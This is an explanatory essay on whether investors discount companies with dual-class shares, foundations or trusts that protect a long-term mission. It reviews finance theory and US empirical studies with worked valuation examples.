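# Do capital markets penalize governance structures built to protect a long-term mission?

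## What it means for a market to penalize a control structure

A company can raise money by selling shares of its ownership. An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on part of any profit the company pays out, and on part of the price if someone buys the whole company. It also gives the holder a vote on major decisions and on who sits on the board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive. Economists call these cash-flow rights and voting rights. In an initial public offering, or IPO, a company sells shares to the general public for the first time. Holders can then trade them with one another on a stock exchange, at a price everyone can see.

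Some founders want to raise money from the public without giving it voting control. They may like being in charge. They may also have a purpose that they expect ordinary shareholders to sacrifice for profit, so they keep control themselves or leave it with a foundation, a trust or a state that will protect that purpose. Whether investors penalize such companies is an old question in finance, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a penalty.

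### Votes without the money

The usual device is to issue dual-class shares, two classes of share with different numbers of votes. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008), in *What's in a vote?*, use the Finish Line, a US retail chain, as their example. It sold class A shares with one vote each to the public in 1992, while its founders held class B shares with ten votes each. The company later sold more class A shares on three occasions to pay for about 400 new stores. Afterwards, the three founders owned every class B share and a few class A shares, which gave them 12.8% of the cash-flow rights and 57.9% of the votes. The 45-percentage-point gap between those figures is called the wedge.

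SpaceX did the same on a larger scale in June 2026 with the biggest IPO on record. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, put Elon Musk's stake at about 42% of the cash-flow rights and more than 80% of the votes.

Other structures protect a mission in different ways. A golden share has little or no economic value but carries a veto over named decisions, such as a sale of the company. An industrial foundation is a self-governing non-profit body that holds a controlling stake in a business. Under steward-ownership, control stays with people tied to the company's purpose, and nobody can freely extract the profits. A public benefit corporation is a US for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. This legal form alone changes the directors' duties but not who holds the votes. The AI company Anthropic has added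 a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects a majority of the company's directors but has no claim on its profits, so the wedge between control and economic interest is about as wide as it can be.

### Five things investors can do

"The market" here means the many investors and lenders who each decide whether to provide money to a company and on what terms. They can penalize a control structure in at least five ways, and a company may face one without the others.

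The most familiar penalty is a lower price when the company first sells its shares. After Google announced in 2004 that it would list with two classes of shares, an official at TIAA-CREF, a large US manager of retirement savings, said the shares should sell at "a substantial discount".

Investors can also demand a higher yearly return, which raises the company's cost of equity. Lenders can charge more interest than they charge a similar borrower with ordinary voting rules. On a loan of $100 million, one extra percentage point costs the company $1 million a year, whatever happens to its share price.

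A control structure can also limit how much money a company raises. Founders who insist on keeping a majority of the votes can sell just under half the company if it has one class of share. If their shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one, they keep their majority until their stake falls to one eleventh, or about 9%. Dual-class shares loosen the limit, while a foundation that must hold most of the votes in a single-class company reaches it early. Adams and Ferreira point out that if regulators bar founders from separating votes from economic ownership, founders may respond by selling less to the public.

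Finally, some investors may not buy the shares. Index funds hold whatever shares are on a published list, so they can't buy a company that the list's compiler leaves out. Large investors more often complain than sell, though. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, has a policy of voting against any proposal to create unequal voting rights, which it can do only while it holds shares. Being excluded need not cost the company anything if enough other buyers will pay the same price.

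### One formula, two kinds of discount

A lower price and a higher cost of equity sound like the same complaint. A standard formula, which OpenStax's *Dividend Discount Models (DDMs)*, a chapter of a free finance textbook, explains under the name of the Gordon growth model, shows why they differ:

price = next year's dividend / (required return − growth)

The dividend is the cash the company pays out on each share. The required return, or cost of equity, is the yearly return investors expect before they will hold the share. Growth is the rate at which the dividend rises each year, forever, and it must be lower than the required return. The formula gives the sum of an endless series of dividends, each discounted for the time investors wait to receive it.

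A share with a dividend of 5, a required return of 8% and growth of 3% is priced at 5 / (0.08 − 0.03) = 100. If the company has a controller whom shareholders can't remove, investors might expect a tenth of the cash they would otherwise receive to be spent on pet projects or the mission, and so count on a dividend of 4.50. Or they might expect the full dividend but find the shares riskier to hold, and require a return of 9%.

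| What investors think | Dividend | Required return | Price | Yearly return to a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The structure costs them nothing | 5.00 | 8% | 100 | 8% |
| They will lose a tenth of the cash | 4.50 | 8% | 90 | 8% |
| They want more return for holding the shares | 5.00 | 9% | 83.3 | 9% |

The last column uses a rearranged version of the formula, as in teaching material from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, in which the expected return is next year's dividend divided by the price, plus growth. Someone who pays 90 receives 4.50 in cash and sees the share rise by 2.70, for a total of 7.20, or 8% of the price. This buyer has lost nothing, because the price had already allowed for the missing cash.

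A low valuation and a high cost of equity are different findings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A low price alone doesn't show whether the cost of equity is high. Shares could trade at 90 because a tenth of the cash goes missing and investors require a return of 8%, or because the full dividend is paid and they require about 8.6%.

The formula suits mature companies with steady dividends, but many technology companies pay none. Its result is also sensitive to the required return. Raising that return by one percentage point lowered the price in the table by a sixth, and would have lowered it by a quarter if growth were 5% instead of 3%. When investors demand an extra return, the price therefore falls by a larger share for faster-growing companies.

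### Who pays

If later buyers earn a normal return, somebody else has borne the loss. In the model in Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), it is the owner who sold the shares. This owner also manages the company, sells a fraction of it as non-voting shares, and stays in charge. Before the sale, a dollar of company money spent on the owner's own tastes costs the owner a dollar. After the sale of 40%, it costs the owner 60 cents, so the owner spends more. Buyers expect this. If the company would be worth 100 under the old habits and 90 under the new ones, they pay 40% of 90, which is 36. The owner now has 36 in cash and a remaining stake worth 54, for a total of 90, and so bears the whole loss of 10.

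The tastes that Jensen and Meckling list include office furnishings, a larger computer than the work requires, and charitable contributions. Their model treats a mission the same way as a luxury. They also note that the owner's real sacrifice is less than 10, because the owner values what the money bought. For a founder with a mission, then, the discount is roughly what the mission costs, and the founder has paid it in advance.

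This depends on buyers guessing right. If they underestimate what the controller will take, they overpay and bear the loss. It also depends on the structure being in place when they buy, because people who already hold ordinary shares when a company weakens their votes had no chance to pay less. The discount applies to each share the company sells, so a company that goes back to the market for more money, as the Finish Line did, sells its new shares at the reduced price too.

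This discount is different from underpricing, which is the jump in a share's price on its first day of trading. Suppose similar companies trade at 100, and a dual-class company sells its shares at 85 and they close at 90 that day. The underpricing is 5 and the discount for control is 10. Smart and Zutter found that dual-class companies had less underpricing than others but also lower valuations, so the two can move in opposite directions.

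### Three ways to measure a penalty

A reviewer of the US studies reported on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) that dual-class companies have lower valuations on average, but that conclusions about them depend on the measure used. Researchers mostly use three measures.

Tobin's q is a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. If companies with a certain structure have a lower q than similar companies without it, researchers read the gap as a discount. Replacement cost is hard to observe, so they generally use book value, the figure in the accounts. Bartlett and Partnoy (2018) object in *The Misuse of Tobin's Q* that accounts omit a large part of a company's intangible assets. For example, a company with a market value of 100, recorded assets of 50 and unrecorded know-how worth 25 would have a measured q of 2, when the correct figure is 1.33. Companies rich in know-how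 will therefore have an inflated q for reasons unrelated to voting rights. When Bartlett and Partnoy reran one influential governance study with a better version of q, its results disappeared.

Kahan and Catan (2025), in *Corporate Governance and Firm Value*, would drop q altogether. A change that makes a company more valuable lifts its share price at once and its profits later. Profits that the company keeps then add to its book assets, and q falls back although shareholders are still better off. They took the tenth of US companies whose shares did best in each year from 2000 to 2020, with an average gain of 159%. Five years later, the average q of those companies was indistinguishable from everyone else's. This is a serious problem for using a q gap to measure the size of a penalty. It seems less serious where the harm recurs, since a controller who takes a tenth of the cash every year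 lowers the profit on the same assets every year, and q should stay low as well. A lasting gap is probably some evidence of a penalty, but a poor measure of its size.

Long-run returns are the natural test of the cost of equity. Researchers calculate the abnormal return by taking what shareholders earned over several years and subtracting what shares of similar risk earned. A discount that investors priced correctly produces no abnormal return, because later buyers pay the lower price and earn a normal return on it. Abnormal returns appear when investors have mispriced the shares. In *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang studied US companies whose rules gave shareholders weak rights. These companies' shares earned less than others in the 1990s. The difference was gone from 2000 to 2008, though their q remained lower. Bebchuk and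 colleagues conclude that investors had learned what weak rights cost and had marked the shares down.

Returns can even move in the opposite direction from the cost of equity. If investors raise their required return from 8% to 9%, the price in the example drops from 100 to 83.3 before the higher return begins, so a study that covers the drop will record poor returns for a company whose cost of equity has just gone up. Differences in return are also small relative to random variation. If a group of shares typically strays from its benchmark by 5 percentage points a year, it takes about a century of data to distinguish an extra percentage point of annual return from none. The benchmark itself is also open to dispute because, as Smart and colleagues note, finance has no universally accepted way to compare the risk of two groups of shares.

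Event studies avoid the long wait by measuring returns over a few days. If a company announces a change to its voting rights and its shares fall 2% while the market rises 1%, the abnormal return is about −3%. The method assumes that rational investors build the effect of news into prices immediately, as MacKinlay (1997) states in a survey of the method. The news must also come as a surprise and arrive without other news, which it rarely does. Ben-David, in *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, describes a study of more than 47,000 takeover announcements, in which the buyer's share price reaction had essentially no relation to how the takeover turned out. When Microsoft bought a firm called CyberX for $0.16 billion, its own market value rose by $33.5 billion, so investors were plainly reacting to something about Microsoft. Announcements about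 voting rights are hard to interpret for the same reason, because they also tell investors what the controller is planning. Smart and colleagues concede that when companies merged their two share classes into one, investors may have taken the step as a sign of better results ahead.

### Companies choose their own structures

Whatever measure a study uses, the largest difficulty is that companies usually choose their control structures, and the choice can depend on how investors value them. A founder whose company is in high demand can insist on ten-vote shares and still get a high price. A study will then find that dual-class companies are worth more, even though the extra votes may not have raised their value. The bias can also run the other way. Managers of a company with a low share price have reason to fear a takeover and adopt defences, so a low valuation may be the cause of the structure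 rather than its result.

Researchers try to separate the effect of a control structure from other differences between companies by comparing each company with one of similar size and profit in the same industry. This helps only with differences that the accounts record, and it can miss others, such as family control. In one large US sample that Adams and Ferreira discuss, a founding family held the high-vote shares at 89% of the dual-class companies, so comparing share structures largely meant comparing family companies with the rest.

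The textbook remedy is an instrument, something that pushes companies towards a structure but has no other connection with their value. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, who assembled the first comprehensive data on US dual-class companies, used whether a company was named after a person. Adams and Ferreira doubt that this works, since such a name usually means that a founder or family is still around, which itself affects value. Smart and colleagues found no instrument that the field agrees on. The problem is likely to be worse for the rarer structures. A founder who gives a company to a foundation, or lets a trust elect the board, presumably differs from other founders in ways that databases don't record.

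Laws that change voting rights at many companies at once are unusually valuable as evidence because the companies don't choose the change. Their effects are hard to measure, though, because legislators debate in public and share prices may move long before the vote. The vote also gives every affected company's shares the same news on the same day, so a sample of two hundred companies can amount to little more than one observation.

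## Why investors might pay less for shares without control, and why they might not

Economists have modelled shares without votes since at least the 1980s. Some models predict that outside investors will pay less when a founder keeps control, while others predict a premium because the founder's control makes the company worth more. The prediction depends largely on what the controller can gain at other shareholders' expense and what the controller would do differently if they could lose their job.

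### What a controller can take

Private benefits of control are what a controlling shareholder gains from running a company and doesn't share with the other shareholders. Some are financial, as when the company overpays for an asset it buys from another business the controlling shareholder owns. Others are harder to value in money, such as keeping the top job or running a larger company than makes sense.

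*The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel 2019) explains that the people who run a company normally limit the damage they do for private benefits because they could lose their jobs or would bear much of the loss themselves. Managers of a company with scattered shareholders own little of it, but they can lose their jobs if they do badly or if someone buys the company. A majority owner can't lose the job but bears most of any loss. A controller with most of the votes and a small stake can't lose the job either, and bears only a small part of any loss.

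The effect of a small stake is easy to calculate. Let a be the controller's fraction of the cash-flow rights, B the private benefit from some decision, and ΔV the value the company loses by it. The controller comes out ahead whenever

a × ΔV < B, or equivalently ΔV < B / a

A controller who owns 25% of a company will accept a company loss of up to $400 million for a private benefit of $100 million, while one who owns 5% will accept a loss of up to $2 billion. As the controller's stake shrinks, harmful decisions become more likely, and each can do more harm.

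Founders can sometimes sell most of their shares after a company goes public and still control it. When Snap, the owner of Snapchat, listed in 2017, its two founders each held about 18% of the equity. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that Snap's voting rules would let them sell down to 1.4% each and keep control. Anyone buying on the first day therefore had to consider the founders' incentives years later as well as at the listing.

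The law stops some of this, but it does more about overpriced deals with the controller's other businesses than about ordinary business decisions, such as whether to expand or accept an offer for the company. A mission is likely to affect these ordinary decisions. The rules on controllers may also be loosening. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025), a new law in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, counts shareholders as controlling only if they have at least a third of the votes or a contractual right to appoint most of the board. That leaves out many founders who run their companies with fewer votes, though not those who hold a majority through shares that carry ten votes each.

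Shareholders without votes may also miss out on a better owner. Grossman and Hart, and separately Harris and Raviv, modelled this in 1988 as a contest between two bidders for a company. Burkart and Lee (2008) explain the logic in their survey of the theory, *One Share – One Vote*. For example, a company might have 100 shares, worth 1.00 each under its current managers and 1.20 each under a rival. The managers get private benefits of 20 from being in charge, and the rival would get 5. Including these benefits, the company is worth 125 under the rival and 120 under the managers, so the rival ought to win.

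| Shares with votes | Most the rival will pay | Most the managers will pay | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 + 5 = 125 | 100 + 20 = 120 | Rival |
| 50 | 60 + 5 = 65 | 50 + 20 = 70 | Managers |

Both sides bid only for the shares that carry votes. When half the shares have none, each bid reflects half of the company's value to shareholders but all of the bidder's private benefits, so the managers win. The non-voting shares end up worth 1.00 when they could have been worth 1.20.

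Non-voting shares don't always hurt shareholders who sell in a takeover. Grossman and Hart noticed that if the better bidder would also gain more private benefits from control, it wins anyway. When there are fewer voting shares, the losing bidder can offer more of its private benefits for each one, so the winner has to pay more per voting share. When one founder holds the votes, however, that extra payment goes to the founder. A founder with few shares is mostly selling private benefits, and may turn down a buyer who would have made everyone else better off.

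### What protection can buy

The case against a discount begins with the worry that shareholders remove managers too early. Burkart and Lee cite Jeremy Stein's 1988 work on managers who fear a takeover. If a low share price invites a bid, managers have reason to favour projects that show profits soon, even when slower ones are worth more.

Chemmanur and Jiao (2012) turned this into a theory of dual-class shares. In their model, as Adams and Ferreira describe it, a founder knows more about their own talent than outsiders, who see only a track record. The founder can pick a project whose quality soon becomes clear, or a more valuable one that looks disappointing at first. With ordinary shares, early disappointment can set off a fight for control, so the founder picks the first project. Extra votes remove that threat, but they also let an untalented founder shirk.

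Suppose the quick project is worth 100 and the slow one 130, and only a founder whom shareholders can't remove will choose the slow one. A bad founder whom they can't remove costs the company 50. If p is the chance that the founder is bad, the company's expected value is

without protection: 100

with protection: 130 − 50p

Suppose a company is worth 100 without protection from shareholder control. With protection, it is worth 130 under a good founder and 80 under a bad one. Protection then raises the company's expected value as long as the chance of a bad founder is below 60%. If that chance is 20%, the company is worth 120 with protection, and investors should pay a fifth more for shares that give them no control.

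The 60% threshold is generous to founders because it assumes even bad ones choose the slow project and earn the extra 30. If a bad founder sticks with the quick project and still costs 50, protection gains 30 with probability 1 − p and loses 50 with probability p, so the threshold drops to 37.5%. The first version also assumes no founder would choose the slow project without protection. If half of them would, protection adds only 15 on average, and the threshold in that version falls from 60% to 30%. Investors who think shareholders are reasonably patient should therefore be much less willing to pay for protection. They should also care who the founder is. In Chemmanur and Jiao's model, the founders who choose dual-class shares have strong reputations and work in industries where slow projects are worth the most.

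Another argument for protecting a founder's control holds even if shareholders never misjudge a project. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) models a founder whose effort has value only inside one company. Once the founder has done the work, shareholders would rather have a manager who takes no private benefits, and they can't credibly promise to keep the founder on. A founder who expects this works less hard from the start. In the model, permanent control solves the problem, and the private benefits become part of the founder's reward.

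These benefits grow with time, because a founder can take them more easily after longer in office. In the model, the founder takes a fraction φ(1 − e^(−τt)) of the company's cash after t years, where φ is the most the founder can ever take and τ is how quickly the fraction approaches φ. With φ at 20% and τ at 0.1, the founder takes 8% of the cash after five years, 13% after ten and 17% after twenty. The gains from harder work start immediately, while the largest losses come much later and have little effect on an early share price. For moderate values of φ, a young company's shares therefore sell at a premium that later becomes a discount.

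However, Kim and colleagues show that founders will sometimes choose permanent control even when it lowers the share price, because they enjoy the private benefits of control and bear only part of the loss.

Fear of losing control can also hold back investment. Banerjee (2005), in *Dual-class share issues and mitigating the costs of corporate democracy*, gives the example of a manager who owns half the shares of a company worth $2 and enjoys being in charge. Selling voting shares to invest another $1 would cut the manager's stake to a third and the chance of keeping control to 80%. Investing $2 would cut the stake to a quarter and the chance to 60%. The manager invests only $1, although the other shareholders would gain more from the larger investment. If the company can sell non-voting shares, the manager invests the full $2. The outside shareholders' holding is then worth about $1.06 instead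 of $1.058, a very small gain, because the same protection keeps out a rival who would run the company better. Banerjee expects non-voting shares to be worthwhile mainly for companies with many opportunities to grow.

### When separate votes make control easier to sell

All these arguments rest on the assumption that extra votes make a controller harder to replace, but in some models extra votes make a controller easier to replace. Adams and Ferreira give these models a lot of weight, and Ferreira co-wrote one of the main ones.

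In that model, by Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner (2015), a company has two large shareholders, one of whom is in control. Each knows how well they would run the company, but not how well the other would. If votes and cash-flow rights are bundled, the controller can hand over control only by selling a large block of shares, and has an incentive to hold out for a higher price. The deal may fail even when the other shareholder would do a better job. If control can be transferred separately, they don't have to negotiate a share price. Both keep their shares and report how well they would run the company, and the better one takes over. Neither gains from lying, because a shareholder who won control that way would own part of a worse company.

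This holds only if neither of them cares about private benefits. If the model requires controllers to hold a minimum stake to limit the private benefits they take, shares have to change hands again and part of the problem returns.

At, Burkart and Lee (2011) get a similar result for a company with many small shareholders. For example, its shares might be worth 1.00 today, 1.40 under a strong bidder and 1.20 under a weak one. Shareholders can't tell which kind of bidder they are facing, so they refuse to sell for less than the average of 1.30. The weak bidder would improve the company but would overpay by 0.10 a share. On 100 shares that is a loss of 10, and if the bidder's private benefits are only 6, there is no bid. If only 50 shares carry votes, the bidder needs to buy only those, the loss is 5, and the bid goes ahead. The same mechanism can also allow harmful takeovers. If the shares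 were worth 1.25 to begin with, the weak bidder would make the company worse, and it would be better for all 100 shares to carry votes, since that would prevent the bid.

These models seem to offer little reassurance to investors in a company with a mission-protecting structure. They explain how control can pass to someone better at running the business, but this requires a controller willing to give it up. A founder might do so for the right price, but a foundation or trust exists to keep control where it is, and its rules may not let it sell at all.

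### What a mission adds

A controller with a mission may give up profit on purpose, and the structure exists partly to make that possible. Investors can price this like any other risk, multiplying its probability by the size of the loss. If there is a 5% chance that the controller will one day halt a product that makes up 20% of the company's value, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, so a share that would otherwise sell for 100 should sell for 99.

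Most valuation studies couldn't detect a discount of 1%, which would lower a Tobin's q of 2 to 1.98. Kim and colleagues estimate that q rises by 0.21 when companies adopt dual-class shares, about ten times the size of that drop. If a study finds no discount at companies with a mission, investors may be ignoring the mission or pricing it correctly.

The 5% in this example is the chance over the company's whole life. If it were 5% in every year and the product kept its value, the discount would be nearly 8% at a required return of 8%. The discount would also be larger if the company depended on a single product. But only halts that a profit-minded board would have refused should count, and such a board would sometimes withdraw a dangerous product too, for fear of lawsuits. Whatever its size, the loss needn't raise the cost of equity much, because one controller's decision to halt one product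 has little to do with the rest of the stock market, and investors who hold hundreds of companies can absorb the surprise.

A mission may also make shares worth more to investors. Adams and Ferreira point to a model by Rotemberg and Saloner (2000) in which a manager with a strong bias towards one strategy makes the company more valuable. Employees trust the manager to stick with that strategy, so they put effort into skills that are useful only under it. A structure that keeps the mission in place after the manager has gone could plausibly have the same effect. Some investors will also pay more for a vision they like. One small buyer of SpaceX shares told Bloomberg "I'm willing to overpay for it", but another firm has launched funds that exclude every share associated with Elon Musk.

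### Controllers with no financial stake

Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula is probably little help in judging how a trust would behave as a controller. In the formula, a controller with a stake a would accept a company loss of up to B / a in return for a private benefit B. As a approaches zero, B / a grows without limit, so, taken literally, a controller who owns nothing would accept any loss for the smallest private benefit. But B is likely to be small as well, because trustees with no claim on the profits, and no business of their own that deals with the company, have little to gain from a bad deal. When a and B are both close to zero, B / a could be large or small.

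It becomes useful again if B stands for the value the controller places on the mission. A founder with a 10% stake who gives up $1 billion of company value for a cause loses $100 million personally, while trustees lose nothing. Trustees have less reason than a founder to take money out of the company, but also less reason to care how their principles affect the share price. Investors should therefore prefer a trust if they mainly fear self-dealing, and a founder if they mainly fear that the controller will sacrifice company value for principles.

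Industrial foundations are a mixed case because a foundation usually owns a large block of shares and loses money when the company does, but its board members do not. In an article published by Carlsbergfondet, the Danish foundation behind the brewer Carlsberg, the economist Steen Thomsen explains that a founder's heirs can't inherit or divide what the foundation holds, and that its board has a duty to serve the foundation's purpose. That purpose often includes the company's long-term development alongside charitable grants, which gives the board a reason to look after the business.

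It is less clear whether trustees will work hard at overseeing a company. In Burkart and Lee's model, an insider who owns no shares receives private benefits equal to a fixed fraction of the company's value, and has no reason to make any effort if that fraction is zero. Trustees therefore need some other motive, such as duty or reputation. Burkart and Lee also note that votes give real authority only to people who know enough to use them. Trustees who meet a few times a year may leave decisions to the managers, in which case investors would be pricing the managers' behaviour more than the trust's.

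Earlier studies found foundation-controlled companies about as profitable as others, a result that Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) call surprising in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*. In theory, foundation control looks bad for investors, because foundations appear to violate two basic principles of the ordinary company, profit maximization and the spreading of risk, as Thomsen (1996) observed in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*.

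Part of the explanation may be that a foundation or trust can dismiss managers, while nobody can dismiss a founder with most of the votes. In Burkart and Lee's analysis, the manager who takes the least from other shareholders owns a large block of non-voting shares. That manager gains when the company does well but can't block their own removal. They consider this arrangement rare because few people will put so much of their wealth into a company they can't influence. A company whose managers own shares while a trust elects the board comes fairly close to it, if the trustees are willing to use their power.

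Such a trust also has less reason to hold back investment. Banerjee's manager avoided issuing new shares because each issue diluted the manager's votes. If a trust's right to elect directors doesn't depend on how many shares it owns, the company can sell new shares to fund investment without weakening the trust's control.

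## Dual-class shares: prices, returns and the effect of age

Dual-class shares are the easiest control structure to study, because hundreds of US companies have issued them and their share prices are public. The first large studies, which covered the 1990s, found that dual-class companies were worth less than others. Later studies found that the difference depends on a company's age. Soon after listing, dual-class companies tend to sell for more than similar companies with one class of share, but some years later they tend to sell for less.

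### The discount of the 1990s

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) studied US companies from 1995 to 2002, when about 6% of those in a standard financial database had two classes of share. Insiders at the dual-class companies held, on average, 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights. Adams and Ferreira report that these companies had a lower Tobin's q than others, but the difference was statistically significant in only one version of the test. There was stronger evidence that q was lower when the wedge between insiders' votes and their cash-flow rights was larger.

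The wedge between insiders' voting rights and cash-flow rights can be wide because they have many votes or because they own little of the company. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick separated the two and found that Tobin's q was lower where insiders had more votes and higher where they had larger cash-flow rights. Only the result for cash-flow rights held up under every method they tried. Investors may therefore worry less about a controller with many votes than about one with little money at stake. This seems to count against control by a trust with no financial stake, but families controlled many of these companies, and a trust may behave differently.

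Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) looked for ways that outside shareholders lose out at 503 dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003. Insiders held 67% of the votes and 39% of the cash-flow rights on average. As the ratio of votes to cash-flow rights rose, chief executives earned more, and each dollar of cash the company held was worth less to outside shareholders. The share price also reacted worse when the company announced a takeover, and large investments added less value. This is what one would expect if controllers spend other people's money carelessly. However, one can't tell from the ratio whether the votes or the cash-flow rights matter, and they didn't try to rule out the possibility that badly run companies choose dual-class shares.

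Smart and colleagues followed 2,622 companies for five years each after they went public between 1990 and 1998. Of these, 253 had two classes of share. Investors paid less per dollar of earnings for the dual-class companies at the IPO and in every later year. Those who bought at the lower price did not earn abnormally low returns afterwards. The insiders who sold the shares apparently bore the cost of the dual-class structure, as Jensen and Meckling's model predicts.

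The dual-class companies of the 1990s were also unusual in other ways, which is a problem for all these comparisons. Many were media companies, family businesses or subsidiaries that a parent company had partly sold off. Researchers adjusted for some of these differences, but a newspaper group and a young software company are hard to compare whatever their share structure.

### Young companies and old ones

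In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2022, published in a journal in 2024), Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste paired dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. Their sample was 8,277 US companies that went public between 1980 and 2019, 695 of them with dual-class shares. For each of the 695, they looked for a single-class company in the same industry that had gone public within two years of it and had between half and twice its assets. If several qualified, they chose the one with the closest profitability. This gave them 563 pairs. Most of the other dual-class companies were too large to have a match.

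Before matching, the dual-class companies had a lower average q than the other companies in every year, much as earlier studies had found. After matching, their average q at the end of the IPO year was 3.20, against 2.81 for their matches, a premium of 14%. The premium then shrank, and by about the seventh year it had become a discount. The table shows the gap in the matched sample after further adjustments for size, profits, debt and research spending.

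| Years since the IPO | Dual-class q minus single-class q |
|---|---|
| End of IPO year | about +0.30 |
| 2 to 4 | +0.10 to +0.20 |
| 5 to 6 | about +0.10 |
| 7 to 8 | below zero |
| 9 or more | about −0.20 |

The seventh year is an approximate turning point. In two of three further tests, the discount appeared only from the ninth year. The pattern still held in the one test that used a version of q that counts know-how and other intangible assets, which answers part of Bartlett and Partnoy's objection to the usual measure. The figures for later years also cover fewer companies. Of 497 dual-class companies with ownership data at the IPO, only 199 were still trading with two classes eight years later, because the others had merged their share classes or left the stock market.

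Another way to avoid comparing unlike companies is to follow the same company before and after it changes its share structure. Kim and colleagues did this with data from 1971 to 2022. An earlier version of their work, a 2019 paper by Kim and Michaely, compared 920 dual-class companies with others and found a premium of roughly 9% at young dual-class companies, which disappeared as they matured. The 2026 version took 186 companies that switched from one class of share to two and compared the change in each one's q with the change at companies in the same industry that kept one class.

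In the years before the switch, the two groups' q moved in parallel. In the year of the switch, q rose by 0.21 more at the switching companies than at the others. Most of that gain lasted for five years, but it had disappeared by the tenth. Kim and colleagues found a slightly larger rise in a smaller test of switches in the early 1980s, when the New York Stock Exchange barred dual-class shares and its rivals allowed them. They compared 22 companies that switched on the rival exchanges with similar companies listed in New York that could not.

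This is probably the best evidence that extra votes themselves raise a company's value for a while. But the companies chose to switch, perhaps because their founders had plans that investors would have liked anyway.

### Why the premium fades

In Kim and colleagues' model, a founder with secure control works harder but takes more from the company as the years pass. Some of their evidence fits both parts of the model. After companies adopted dual-class shares, other inventors cited the companies' patents more often, and this gain was still growing after eight years, when the gain in q had nearly disappeared. The founders' efforts were apparently still producing results while something else was lowering the share price.

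They looked for it in the voting premium, the extra price investors pay for a share with more votes when both classes trade. The premium averaged about 5% and was nearly 10 percentage points higher in the oldest quarter of companies than in the youngest. They took this as a sign that control had become more lucrative, but that interpretation is uncertain. Levit, one of the three authors, also wrote a 2026 paper with Malenko and Maug in which the premium can be zero even when insiders and outside shareholders are in conflict.

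Cremers and colleagues found the early premium in dual-class companies that their founders still ran. Founders held a top job at 52% of the dual-class companies and 40% of the matched single-class companies. In the IPO year, dual-class companies with a founder in charge had a q about 0.70 higher than single-class companies without one. Among single-class companies, q was almost the same with or without a founder in charge.

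The premium also varied with the founder's age. Only companies whose founder was younger than the median age of 49 had a significant premium, averaging 0.57 over the first six years. Their relative q then fell the most, dropping by 1.13 by years seven and eight, which would leave them about 0.56 below the comparison group.

The widening wedge is the paper's main explanation for the later discount. Insiders' average stake fell from 44% to about 35% within four years of the IPO, and the wedge grew from 15 to 23 percentage points over eight years. A founder's wedge can grow even if the founder doesn't trade any shares. For example, a founder might hold 20 shares with ten votes each, early investors together another 20 of the same shares, and the public 60 shares with one vote each. The founder then has 200 of 460 votes, or 43%. High-vote shares usually turn into ordinary ones when their owner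 sells them on the market, so once the early investors have sold, the founder has 200 of 280 votes, or 71%, and still owns a fifth of the company.

At companies where the wedge had widened, q had fallen about 0.5 relative to single-class companies by years seven and eight. At companies where it hadn't widened, q had fallen about 0.2, which could have been chance.

Another explanation is that overexcited investors pay a high price and accept extra votes for the founder, and the price falls when the excitement wears off. Cremers and colleagues accept that this may be partly right, but point out that it doesn't explain why companies fell further in value when the wedge between votes and ownership widened. They also found that sales grew at nearly the same rate in both groups after the IPO, about 42% a year for the dual-class companies and 40% for their single-class matches.

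I find the wedge less convincing as an explanation for the companies with young founders, which fell the most.

 

Their wedges were about the same size as those at companies with older founders, and the founders were no more likely to stay on. Early investors may also sell when they think the price is too high, in which case their selling would come before a fall without causing it. An earlier draft, *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuations* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018), contains another result that fits fading enthusiasm. Only the companies that started with a premium went through the cycle, while those that started with a discount kept it.

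The early premium is probably of limited use to a company that wants to protect a mission for decades, because it will spend most of its life past the seventh year. If the premium comes from having a young founder, a company controlled by a foundation or trust may never receive one.

### What later buyers earn

The two main studies of shareholders' returns, which bear on the cost of equity, disagree. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick found no reliable abnormal return on a portfolio of dual-class shares from 1995 to 2002. They concluded that investors had already priced in the structure.

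*Control risk premium* (Anderson, Ottolenghi and colleagues, 2025) found that outside shareholders in dual-class companies earned more than they would have elsewhere. The sample covered industrial companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, from 2001 to 2017, and most of its dual-class companies had a controlling family. *Family Governance is Not the Problem* (Reeb, 2026), a conference presentation by one of the co-authors, split the companies by who controlled them. The table below gives returns in percentage points a year above those of single-class companies without a controlling family. The last column uses the Fama–French method, which adjusts for company size and valuation.

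| Type of company | Share of sample | Extra return, adjusted for industry | Extra return, Fama–French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-class, family | 8.3% | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Dual-class, no family | 1.0% | 0.8 (not significant) | 3.0 (not significant) |
| Single-class, family | 24.9% | 1.9 | 1.1 (not significant) |

Reeb concludes that investors want extra return for holding shares in family companies, and that unequal voting rights hardly matter. In *The wrong comparison*, a blog post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, he adds that dual-class family companies do not earn significantly higher returns than single-class ones. The table supports this less strongly than he suggests, because the gap between the two is still about 1.5 percentage points a year and there are too few non-family dual-class companies to draw a firm conclusion from.

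The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. With the same random variation as in the earlier example, detecting an extra 2.5 points a year takes about 16 years of data. Anderson and colleagues had 17 years. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick had eight, so they could have missed an extra return of that size.

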